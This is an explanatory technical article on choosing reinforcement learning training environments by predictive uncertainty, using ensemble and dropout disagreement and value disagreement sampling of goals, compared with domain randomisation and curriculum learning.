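# Selecting reinforcement learning environments by predictive uncertainty, compared with curriculum learning and domain randomisation

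## Why the choice of training environments matters

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Trial and error in the physical world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often train agents in a simulator. One simulator can usually produce many versions of the same world, such as mazes with different walls or roads in different weather, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones the agent trains in. One family of methods picks the versions where the agent's predictions are least certain. The main alternatives are to draw versions at random or to arrange them in a deliberate order.

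### Agents, returns and value functions

A simulated robot has to find the exit of a maze whose walls an experimenter can rearrange. At each time step, it observes the few cells around it and moves to a neighbouring one. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the exit or runs out of time. The robot's *policy*, π, is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. In practice, it is a neural network with weights φ.

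The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an exit reward contributes about 0.90 to the return if it comes at step 10 and about 0.37 if it comes at step 100. Training adjusts φ to raise the expected return.

The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from situation s onwards if it keeps to its current policy. The exact function is unknown, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it from the returns the agent obtains. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains how the learning algorithm uses the critic as a baseline. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return was worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm,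 works this way. The critic can also help in choosing environments. Its output at the start of an unfamiliar maze is a forecast of how well the robot will do there, and an algorithm can try to measure how reliable that forecast is.

### Why agents overfit

An agent that has mastered its training mazes may still fail in a new one. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using randomly generated square mazes of 3 to 25 cells a side, in which the agent saw only the 9-by-9 patch around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new mazes from the same generator. Agents trained on 16,000 solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found a gap in video games, where agents needed to train on as many as 10,000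 levels (a level is one fully specified version of the environment) before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones.

Adding levels only partly prevents overfitting, because an agent can also overfit to the generator that makes them. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes this as overfitting at a higher level. So the kind of mazes the robot sees matters as well as the number.

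*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the mechanism with a toy case. An agent that sees only the adjacent cells trains in three small mazes. Following blue tiles leads to the goal in all of them, but in one maze a path of black tiles is quicker. The agent can tell from its first observation which maze it is in, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut in that maze. Training correctly maximises return in the three mazes, but the policy fails in a fourth maze that looks the same at the start as the one with the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't work there, while following the blue tiles would have.

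Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters, either by peeking through every window or by reading a hand-drawn map. Peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo. Map-reading works perfectly in the training zoos, because the robot has learned their maps, so ordinary training selects it. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking is the better policy in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo. The robot's experience fits many ways of reading an unfamiliar map, and it cannot tell which is right. Ghosh and colleagues call this *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and that more experience can reduce.

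Their remedy changes how the agent behaves under that uncertainty. Choosing the training environments, by contrast, supplies the experience the agent is missing, which is the basic reason to let uncertainty guide the choice.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents performed steadily in their training environment but scored consistently low once the mass, friction or gravity changed. Language-model agents also specialise, at least when the environments differ much more than two mazes do. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated household. It gained 78.6 points there and an average of 4.9 points in four other environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in a grid world gained 21.8 points there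 and lost 3.2 elsewhere. The study found much better transfer within a single environment, where training on the easier tasks of a simulated web shop raised the larger model's score on the harder ones by 60.1 points.

### An environment with free parameters

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the choice of environments its usual mathematical form. They start from the standard model of an agent with limited sight, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a discount factor γ, and functions that determine the next state, the agent's observation and the reward. An *underspecified* decision process adds a set Θ of possible settings for the environment's free parameters. The function for the next state becomes

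T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S),

where Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over states. What happens after an action now depends on the parameters θ as well as on the state and the action.

In the maze, θ lists the positions of the walls, the exit and the robot's starting cell. Fixing θ gives an ordinary environment in which policy π has a definite expected return, J_θ(π). In the standard version, the robot is not given θ and must work out the maze from what it sees. Dennis and colleagues also let θ change between time steps, which they used in an experiment where an adversary applied varying forces to a hopping robot's joints. Most maze and terrain experiments set θ once, at the start of each episode.

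Dennis and colleagues describe any method for choosing θ as an *environment policy*, a function that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over parameter settings. Training on every setting is infeasible even for small worlds. A 10 by 10 grid in which each cell is either wall or floor has 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰.

### Random, ordered and adaptive choice

*Domain randomisation* draws θ at random from a fixed range. It needs no information about the agent and almost no extra computation, and Jiang describes it as often a strong baseline. However, useful environments may be rare within the range. Blocks scattered at random hardly ever form a maze, and the agents that Dennis and colleagues trained on such layouts failed every attempt at two human-designed mazes. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, paired random instructions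 with random rooms, so most pairs were impossible to complete. Agents trained on these pairs ended up solving almost none.

*Curriculum learning* trains the agent on tasks in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. A person can set the order in advance, for instance by distance to the exit, or an algorithm can adapt it to the agent's progress. Setting the order by hand requires a measure of difficulty, which Jiang points out is hard to write down when several features of the environment interact, as they do for a robot on rough ground.

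*Unsupervised environment design*, a term from Dennis and colleagues, is the automatic choice or generation of training environments in response to the agent's current state. The developer supplies only the space Θ, without specifying target tasks, and aims for a policy that works across all of it.

The categories overlap. An adaptive method that moves to harder mazes as the robot improves produces a curriculum. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case of environment design in which every environment has the same score.

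*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested fourteen rules for choosing the terrain on which simulated four-legged robots train. Eight numbers, which make up θ, set features of the terrain such as slope, stair height and gap width. The PPO agent and the number of training steps were the same for every rule. On the robot Go1, success on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty ranged from 24.6% under the worst rule to 64.0% under the best, with domain randomisation over the full range at 34.9%. The best rule came close to the maximum of about 70%; in the remaining cases, the test's steering commands would keep even a robot that walked perfectly from reaching the required distance.

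Two other results from the same benchmark temper this. Domain randomisation over easy terrain alone, with no adaptation, reached 61.6% on Go1, so most of the gain there came from a better range of terrain. On another robot, Spot, all fourteen rules finished within 3.8 points of one another. The benchmark is good evidence that the choice of environments can matter a great deal, but none of the fourteen rules used predictive uncertainty, so the benchmark does not show whether uncertainty is a good basis for that choice.

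### Three meanings of "the edge of competence"

Adaptive methods often aim to train the agent at the edge, or frontier, of its competence. People use this phrase for three different quantities, and the difference matters in practice.

One definition places the edge where the agent has the *lowest score*, J_θ(π). An algorithm that searches for such environments is rewarded for building impossible ones. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, it cut the goal off from the robot, and in their hopping-robot experiment it drove the agent's reward to zero once they lifted the limits on the algorithm's strength.

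Another criterion is to choose environments where the agent succeeds about half the time. If p is the agent's success rate in an environment, the environment's learnability is defined as p(1−p), which is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds and highest at p = ½. The reasoning is that an agent has most to learn from tasks it can do sometimes but not yet reliably.

The last definition, the *least certain prediction*, places the edge where an estimate of the agent's future return, or of some other outcome, is least reliable. An algorithm can judge this by how much several networks disagree, or by how much one network's predictions vary when random parts of it are switched off. Jiang notes that some exploration methods already reward an agent for reaching states where an ensemble of predictive models disagrees. Selecting environments this way applies the idea to whole mazes rather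 than to single states.

An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose that three separately trained critics each predict, from the start of the episode, the robot's chance of reaching the exit. (With a reward of 1 at the exit and no discounting, the value of the starting position is exactly this chance.)

| Maze | Success rate p | p(1−p) | Predictions of the three critics | Highest minus lowest |
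|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Door on the only route opens in half of all episodes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Layout unlike any in training | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Familiar layout | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.02 |

Selecting the maze with the lowest score gives the walled-off one, where there is nothing to learn. Selecting the maze where the robot succeeds about half the time gives the one with the unreliable door, where practice is also useless because the robot already does all it can and the rest is chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty, which more experience cannot reduce). Selecting the maze where the critics disagree most gives the unfamiliar layout.

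The example of the unreliable door makes uncertainty look like a better selection rule than it is. If the door were replaced by a long winding corridor that the robot was halfway through learning to navigate, and the critics had watched it succeed in half of its attempts, they would still agree on 0.5. A rule based on disagreement would then pass over the corridor, while p(1−p) would correctly rank it first, because the robot can still improve there. Uncertainty about how well an agent will do is different from room for improvement, and selecting by uncertainty relies on the two going together.

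### The selection loop

Whatever the meaning of the edge, the methods run the same cycle, which Dennis and colleagues state in outline: generate environments to suit the current policy, train in them, and repeat until the policy stops changing or the resources run out. In more detail:

1. Score a set of candidate environments θ, using the current agent or its predictions.
2. Choose one or more of them, usually at random with a higher probability for higher scores.
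3. Train the agent in the chosen environments.
4. Update the scores, along with any networks that produce them, because the agent has changed.

Domain randomisation fits the cycle with a constant score, so that it can skip the first and last steps.

For example, prioritised level replay, which Jiang helped to develop, keeps a store of high-scoring levels. In each episode, it either replays a stored level and updates its score, or draws a new level at random and scores it. A level's score can become outdated as the agent learns, so the method also gives extra weight to levels the agent has not played recently.

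Scoring environments can also take up much of the simulation. In the robot benchmark, Gilewicz and colleagues found that the methods that store levels used between a fifth and a quarter of their simulation steps on scoring alone, without updating the agent. One of them trained Go1 on only 786 million of its billion steps. Another rule in the benchmark avoided separate scoring by counting successes in the training episodes and moving to harder terrain when at least half of them succeeded. But a success rate can only be measured in environments the agent has already attempted. A score based on networks' predictions at the starting position needs no attempts, though it does require training enough networks for their disagreement to be informative.

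## How ensembles and dropout measure an agent's uncertainty

A single critic's prediction for an unfamiliar maze includes no measure of its reliability. An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks, and the spread of their predictions provides that measure. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread from a single network.

### Training an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe on which much later work relies. For a critic, it goes as follows:

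1. Create M networks of the same design, with weights φ₁, …, φ_M, and draw each network's initial weights at random. Their recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the same data, shuffled into a different random order, so that each learns from different batches.
3. Run all M networks on the new situation. Their average is the forecast, and the variance of their predictions is the disagreement.

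An older technique, the bootstrap, also gives each network its own resampled dataset. It draws N examples with replacement from a set of N, so the chance of missing any given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37, and each network sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling gave enough variety.

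Suppose the robot has finished hundreds of episodes in mazes with one short corridor, reaching the exit in 90% of them, but has never been in a spiral maze. Training penalises a network that predicts 0.4 for a short-corridor maze, so all five networks move towards 0.9 whatever their initial weights. No training episode corrects their predictions for a spiral maze. Those predictions depend on how each network's weights extend what it learned from other mazes, so they can differ widely.

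Nothing guarantees that the networks' predictions will differ, though. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out that if an agent has never received a reward, every network can fit its experience perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Disagreement can therefore disappear when the agent has most to learn. To prevent this, they add to each network f_k a second network p_k, whose random weights never change. Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum f_k + p_k fits the data. Where there are data, f_k learns to cancel out p_k. Elsewhere, training does not make it do so, and the random p_k keep the predictions apart. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they proved that this procedure, with noise also added to the training data, gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior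 (the distribution over the model's parameters after updating on the data by Bayes' rule).

Measuring a critic's uncertainty is also difficult because a critic usually learns partly from its own predictions of the value of later states. Osband and colleagues imagine a state s₁ that always leads to s₂ without reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent that is unsure of the value of s₂ should be equally unsure of the value of s₁. But if an algorithm fits a mean and a variance for s₁ by squared error, treating the value of s₂ as an independent random target, the best-fitting variance is zero. An ensemble avoids this if each member learns from its own prediction for s₂, because the differences between members' predictions for later states then carry back to earlier ones.

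### Monte Carlo dropout and its cost

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, the algorithm switches off each unit with some probability, say 0.1, choosing again at random for each example. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with different units off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average.

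As with ensembles, training pushes every thinned version of the network towards the right answer on the training examples but does nothing to make them agree on other inputs. Gal and Ghahramani also justified the method theoretically by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested dropout on a small reinforcement learning task, in which an agent with nine simple eyes collected red circles and avoided green ones. The agent chose actions using a single random dropout pass, so it explored more where its estimates varied. Its average reward rose above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the usual method of taking an occasional random action. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because, according to the paper,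 it kept sampling random moves.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the training and memory of one network, although the five can train in parallel. Dropout needs one network and one training run, but usually more passes per prediction. To score 1,000 candidate mazes, the ensemble makes 5,000 passes, and dropout with T = 40 makes 40,000. Those passes can also run in parallel. Overall, dropout usually takes much less computation unless the algorithm scores far more environments than it trains in.

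Some methods reduce the computation that ensembles need. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, let the members share their early layers and gave each its own output layers, or head. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied how members represented the distribution of returns and found that small mixed ensembles explored difficult environments better than larger uniform ones. The thesis also analyses random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network and its imitation error serves as the measure of uncertainty. Zanger shows that, in an idealised setting, this error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble, which gives some theoretical support for using distillation, a method that needs far less training.

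### Whether dropout variance shrinks with more data

An uncertainty estimate should fall as evidence accumulates, but Osband and colleagues argue that an estimate from dropout may not. Training minimises an average loss, which does not change if every example is copied a hundred times. The best weights therefore stay the same, and the developer fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the predictions vary as much after a hundred identical observations as after one.

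They concede that this argument is somewhat contrived. Exact copies would not change an ordinary ensemble's best fit either, but its members already agree at the copied points, whereas dropout predictions can still vary there. *BFBrain* (2023), which applies uncertainty-guided data collection to particle physics, explains why the problem extends beyond copies. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its variance only by shrinking its weights, and a network whose weights are all zero has no variance but predicts nothing. The paper concludes that comparing such estimates between rounds of data collection is unprincipled at best. In a selection loop, a maze that the robot has already mastered could keep a high score and continue to take up training time.

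The main reply is to let the algorithm learn the dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does this by replacing the on-or-off choice for each unit with a smooth approximation, so that ordinary training can adjust the rate. On images of handwritten digits, the learned rates fell as the training set grew, and reached zero in the first two layers. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast the estimate approaches the right answer.

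The most relevant test is in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained agents in a grid of two rooms, always starting on the left with the goal on the right. They then moved the start and the goal step by step until the two had swapped rooms, and checked whether uncertainty rose. They also built a second environment with continuous states. Ensembles with ten heads reliably detected the unfamiliar situations, but concrete dropout did not, even though it learns its dropout rate.

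*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tests dropout in a simpler experiment, fitting a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. With a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, uncertainty rose inside the gap, as it should, but dropout's variance stayed roughly constant across the range. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts made uncertainty rise in the gap again, but the combination is itself an ensemble and needs as much computation as one.

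Results also differ on how much dropout's settings matter. Gal and Ghahramani found that networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost identical uncertainty once trained. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, found highly inconsistent maps of uncertainty when it varied the dropout rate, the length of training or the network's architecture. Dropout may still be good enough for a particular simulator, but before using it to choose environments, a developer should check that its variance rises in environments held back from training.

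### Splitting the variance

The ensemble's predictions allow an approximate separation of epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance. Let the outcome be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for failing, let member m predict success with probability p_m, and let p̄ be the average prediction. Pick a member at random, then draw an outcome with the probability it predicts. The variance of that outcome is

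p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + average of (p_m − p̄)².

The identity holds because the first average on the right equals p̄ minus the average of p_m², and the second equals the average of p_m² minus p̄², so the average of p_m² cancels, leaving p̄ − p̄². The first average estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain if each member's probability were correct. The second is the variance of p_m across members and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

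| Predictions of three members | Average p̄ | Average of p(1−p) | Variance of p across members | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.250 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 (the unfamiliar maze from earlier) | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.240 |

An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 has the same average prediction and the same total variance (0.25) as one whose members predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but only the second ensemble's members disagree. An algorithm that uses only the average, or learnability computed from it, cannot distinguish the two cases and may send the robot to the maze with the unreliable door.

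The same split works for outcomes other than success and failure. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, the total uncertainty is the average of the predicted variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of the predicted means (epistemic). For returns, Jiang and colleagues have each member predict a list of quantiles (the return that the agent should exceed 90% of the time, 80% of the time, and so on). Epistemic uncertainty is then the variance of each quantile across members, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance among the quantiles after averaging over members. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same kind of ensemble to separate the two types of uncertainty when choosing which past experiences an agent should learn from again.

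A network that predicts a distribution of returns does not measure epistemic uncertainty by itself. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. With more flips, beliefs about its bias concentrate around one half, which shows that less is left to learn, while the predicted distribution of a single flip stays split between heads and tails however much has been learned.

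Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric also depends on what input the network receives. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent often can't tell which environment it is in, and that the same observation can then have different values for reasons the agent can't observe. They count this uncertainty as aleatoric. In the maze, critics that receive only the cells around the starting position would all learn the average success rate over mazes that look alike from there, so their predictions would agree. To detect that one of those mazes is unfamiliar, they would need the environment parameters θ or the whole layout as input.

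*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) identifies a problem with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Suppose that a single hidden flip of a fair coin decides every outcome in region B, and that all the training data come from region A, where outcomes are unrelated to the coin. No amount of data from A reveals how the coin landed, but one observation in B does. The standard mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but it doesn't meet the usual definition, which assumes more data of the same kind. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. This is a good argument for selecting environments, since more episodes in familiar mazes may never remove uncertainty that one episode in the right maze would resolve.

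### Value, action and next state

An ensemble can predict several things about an environment, and disagreement about each gives a selector different information. Disagreement about *value* concerns the return of the whole episode. It takes the least computation, since each network needs only one pass at the starting position. Value disagreement sampling, for example, uses it to choose goals for an agent. It shows where the forecast of success is unreliable, but not which part of the maze is responsible.

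Disagreement among the networks about the best *action* shows where the agent hasn't settled on how to behave. Sedlmeier and colleagues measured a related quantity, the uncertainty in the predicted return of the agent's chosen action. Each score covers only one position, so an algorithm has to visit or simulate many positions and combine their scores. Disagreement over actions can also be harmless. If two corridors are equally short, the networks may split evenly between them, and practice would not help the robot.

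An ensemble that predicts the *next state* consists of world models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. Their disagreement shows where the environment's behaviour is unfamiliar, even if the agent has never earned a reward there. This measure doesn't account for whether the unfamiliar part matters for the task, so a strange but irrelevant moving object could raise the score of an otherwise easy maze. Scoring a whole environment this way requires following the agent for many steps, either in the simulator or in a sequence of states predicted by the model.

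### Whether disagreement tracks error

Ensemble disagreement could be informative in its size or only in how it ranks inputs. A selector that picks the highest scores mostly needs the ranking to be right, and there are good reasons to distrust the size. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, rescales ensemble spread because its typical size varies from task to task. Young derives a formula for the variance of networks that fit one dataset exactly, α²‖P_N x⋆‖², where α is the scale of the random initial weights and ‖P_N x⋆‖ measures how far the new input x⋆ lies in directions that the training data don't constrain. Doubling α quadruples every score, although the agent's knowledge has not changed. The ranking stays the same because α is the same for every input.

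Young also proves that disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains. When networks are trained across many datasets to make the best possible prediction from the data they receive as input, they all converge on the same answer, including the same 50–50 forecast where the data don't favour either outcome. In the experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat.

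Most recent tests in reinforcement learning of whether disagreement ranks cases in the same order as error concern world models. They use rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five world models built on the same image encoder. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 in situations like those of the training policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, in situations produced by random behaviour. Two other families of models scored 0.776 and 0.417 on a range of situations. A correction for distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking in the family Vakalis designed it for, but made it slightly worse in the other two. Disagreement is therefore least dependable far from the training data, where it would be most useful for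 selecting environments.

Errors that build up over many imagined steps are another weak point. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that train on their own models' predictions. It compared 50-step predictions with the simulator in four simulated control tasks. From unfamiliar starting points, the disagreement of five predictors began high, as it should, but soon dropped to the level seen from familiar starting points, while the physical error kept growing. The imagined episodes appeared to drift towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree. The models also overestimated the rewards. A selector that averages disagreement over a long imagined episode could therefore rate an unfamiliar environment as familiar.

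Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, ran the most direct test of whether disagreement reveals a change in the physical world. Their task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. The world model, DINO-WM, uses a fixed, pretrained encoder to turn each camera image into a list of features. A predictor then forecasts the next features from the last three frames and the action. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors on resampled sets of 4,000 episodes. Errors in feature space are hard to interpret, so they also trained a small network to read the block's position from the features, which let them express error in pixels of the simulator's image.

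On familiar physics, disagreement ranked the physical error of one-step predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined episode. This happened without the drift towards familiar situations that Berger and colleagues found, since disagreement kept rising over 50 steps.

They then changed the world partway through each of 200 episodes and compared each episode with an identical one without the change. The predictors still received real frames, so their input could contain evidence of the change.

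| Change | Physical error, relative to no change | Disagreement, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, before it appears in the input | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | × 1.04 (the position reader's own error) | × 1.13 |

The shove could not change the predictors' disagreement at the moment of impact, because they had not yet seen the displaced block. Two steps later, after they had seen it, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal episodes, went off in only 2% of episodes with a slippery floor. In a separate test where the predictors received no new frames, unfamiliar sequences of actions multiplied their error by 2.6 by the tenth step, but multiplied disagreement by only 1.2.

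Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors having learned to ignore the block's motion. When they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion, the predictions hardly got worse, even on the slippery floor. The information was present, since a simple classifier could often recognise the slippery floor from the same features. But all the training data had the same frictionless contact, and the block normally moved only when pushed, so the predictors could do well without tracking its motion. All three networks made the same mistake because they ignored the same evidence, and Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied initial weights would not help.

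The study covers only one task and one world model, and its three predictors received only about 5% of the training steps of the released version. However, the released predictor also ignored motion, which suggests that undertraining does not explain the result. An agent that trains across many environments is less prone to this failure, and Khan and Šiljak expect that training with varied friction would probably fix this case. But they expect the same failure for anything else that stays constant in the training data.

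Ensemble disagreement can help distinguish between environments only if the parameter that varies affects the networks' input. New walls in a maze change that input, so disagreement may change too. A change in friction or mass may leave the first image identical, and each network that receives only that image must then make the same prediction for both settings. Supplying θ as an input allows the predictions to differ, although the networks still need experience of varied settings to learn that the parameter matters.

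The gap between the predicted and observed next frame did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its normal level. But an algorithm can calculate this gap, like a success rate, only after the agent has acted in the environment.

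## Choosing goals where value estimates disagree

The goal is the easiest part of an environment to vary. If a robot arm has to push a box to a marked spot, moving the spot creates a new task without changing the table, the box or the physics. When only the goal varies, the environment parameters θ consist of just the goal, written g. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) proposed choosing goals on which several value functions disagree, a method called *value disagreement sampling*. Of two later methods based on the same idea, Query the Agent compares predictions of the next state, and TEACH compares one value function with its earlier versions.

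### The sampling rule

The policy takes the state and the goal as inputs, so a single network learns to pursue every goal. The reward is 0 at any step where the agent (or the object it is moving) is close enough to the goal, and −1 at every other step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that never reaches the goal in a 50-step episode has a return of −50.

The method uses a variant of the value function, the *Q-function*. Q(s, a, g) predicts the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy towards g. Zhang and colleagues train K of these networks, separately from the agent's own critic, with K = 3 in their main experiments. Each episode then goes as follows:

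1. Draw N candidate goals g₁, …, g_N uniformly from the space of goals.
2. For each candidate, compute the K predicted returns from the starting state and their standard deviation, δ(g).
3. Choose one candidate at random, with probability P(gᵢ) = δ(gᵢ) / (δ(g₁) + … + δ(g_N)).
4. Let the agent attempt that goal, and store each step it takes.
5. Update each Q-function on its own random batch of stored steps, and update the policy.

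In step 5, each network moves its prediction towards r + γQ(s′, a′, g), where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and Q is that network's own prediction.

An invented example shows the rule at work with four candidates.

| Candidate goal | Three predicted returns | δ(g) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the start | −5, −5, −6 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Just beyond the area the agent has mastered | −20, −32, −44 | 9.8 | 87% |
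| Sealed room, attempted many times | −49, −50, −50 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Unexplored room where the networks happen to agree | −30, −31, −31 | 0.5 | 4% |

The sampling probabilities depend only on relative disagreement, so doubling every δ leaves them unchanged. The rule also favours boundary goals less strongly than the table suggests. If only 10 of 1,000 candidates lay at the boundary, and the other 990 had the small δ of the remaining rows, the agent would attempt a boundary goal in about 17% of episodes, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. A developer could strengthen this preference by squaring δ or taking its exponential, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between such variants in their mazes.

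### Hindsight experience replay

An untrained arm fails to reach most goals, so nearly every stored reward is −1 and the Q-functions get almost no information about which actions help. Zhang and colleagues address this by adding a technique from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017). *Hindsight Experience Replay* explains the technique with the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss except that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

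Hindsight experience replay stores each episode with its original goal and also with one or more substitute goals that the agent reached, such as its final position. It recalculates the rewards for each substitute goal, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes a successful example for another. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The method requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen under a different policy or for a different goal. Zhang and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy and a critic from stored steps. Their training batches contained about four relabelled steps for every original one.

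Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent must match a random target string. A standard Q-learning network succeeded only up to n = 13, or about 8,000 possible strings. With hindsight replay, it succeeded up to n = 50, or about 10¹⁵ strings.

Hindsight replay doesn't carry over to environment parameters such as walls or friction. If an algorithm relabelled a stored path with a different maze layout, the path might run through a wall. Because hindsight replay supplies much of the learning signal in goal selection, results from goal selection may not transfer to selecting whole environments.

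### Whether disagreement marks the boundary

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Q-functions will confidently predict high returns for easy goals and low returns for goals that are much too hard. Their predictions should differ only for goals at the boundary of the agent's ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random actions the agent takes while training, which occasionally carry it to a goal just beyond those it has mastered. Such successes are rare, so the Q-functions' predictions for these goals vary more.

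They checked this in two mazes by mapping the agent's return and the networks' disagreement for every possible goal. Disagreement was highest around the edge of the area the agent could reach, and the chosen goals moved further from the start as training went on. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, was less convinced by the maps, noting that the pattern of disagreement changed little during training and was far from a clean border moving outwards.

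The argument has several gaps. One is that the predictions at the start of training reflect only the networks' random initial weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of goals is then close to uniform. This does little harm, because uniform sampling is the main alternative to the method.

Goals the agent has never tried are a more serious problem. The same reviewer pointed out that some networks may predict zero or an average value for every unfamiliar goal, while others extrapolate to very large or small values. The disagreement could be high or low, and could change with every update. In the last row of the table it happens to be low, so the agent would rarely visit that room even if it could easily learn to reach it.

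The networks also have to learn to predict low values confidently for impossible goals. Hindsight replay can't teach them this, because it only relabels episodes with goals the agent has reached. In one of the mazes, walls completely close off the centre. The networks can learn that goals there are unreachable only from failed attempts or by generalising from failures nearby, so the agent may spend episodes on impossible goals before it learns to avoid them.

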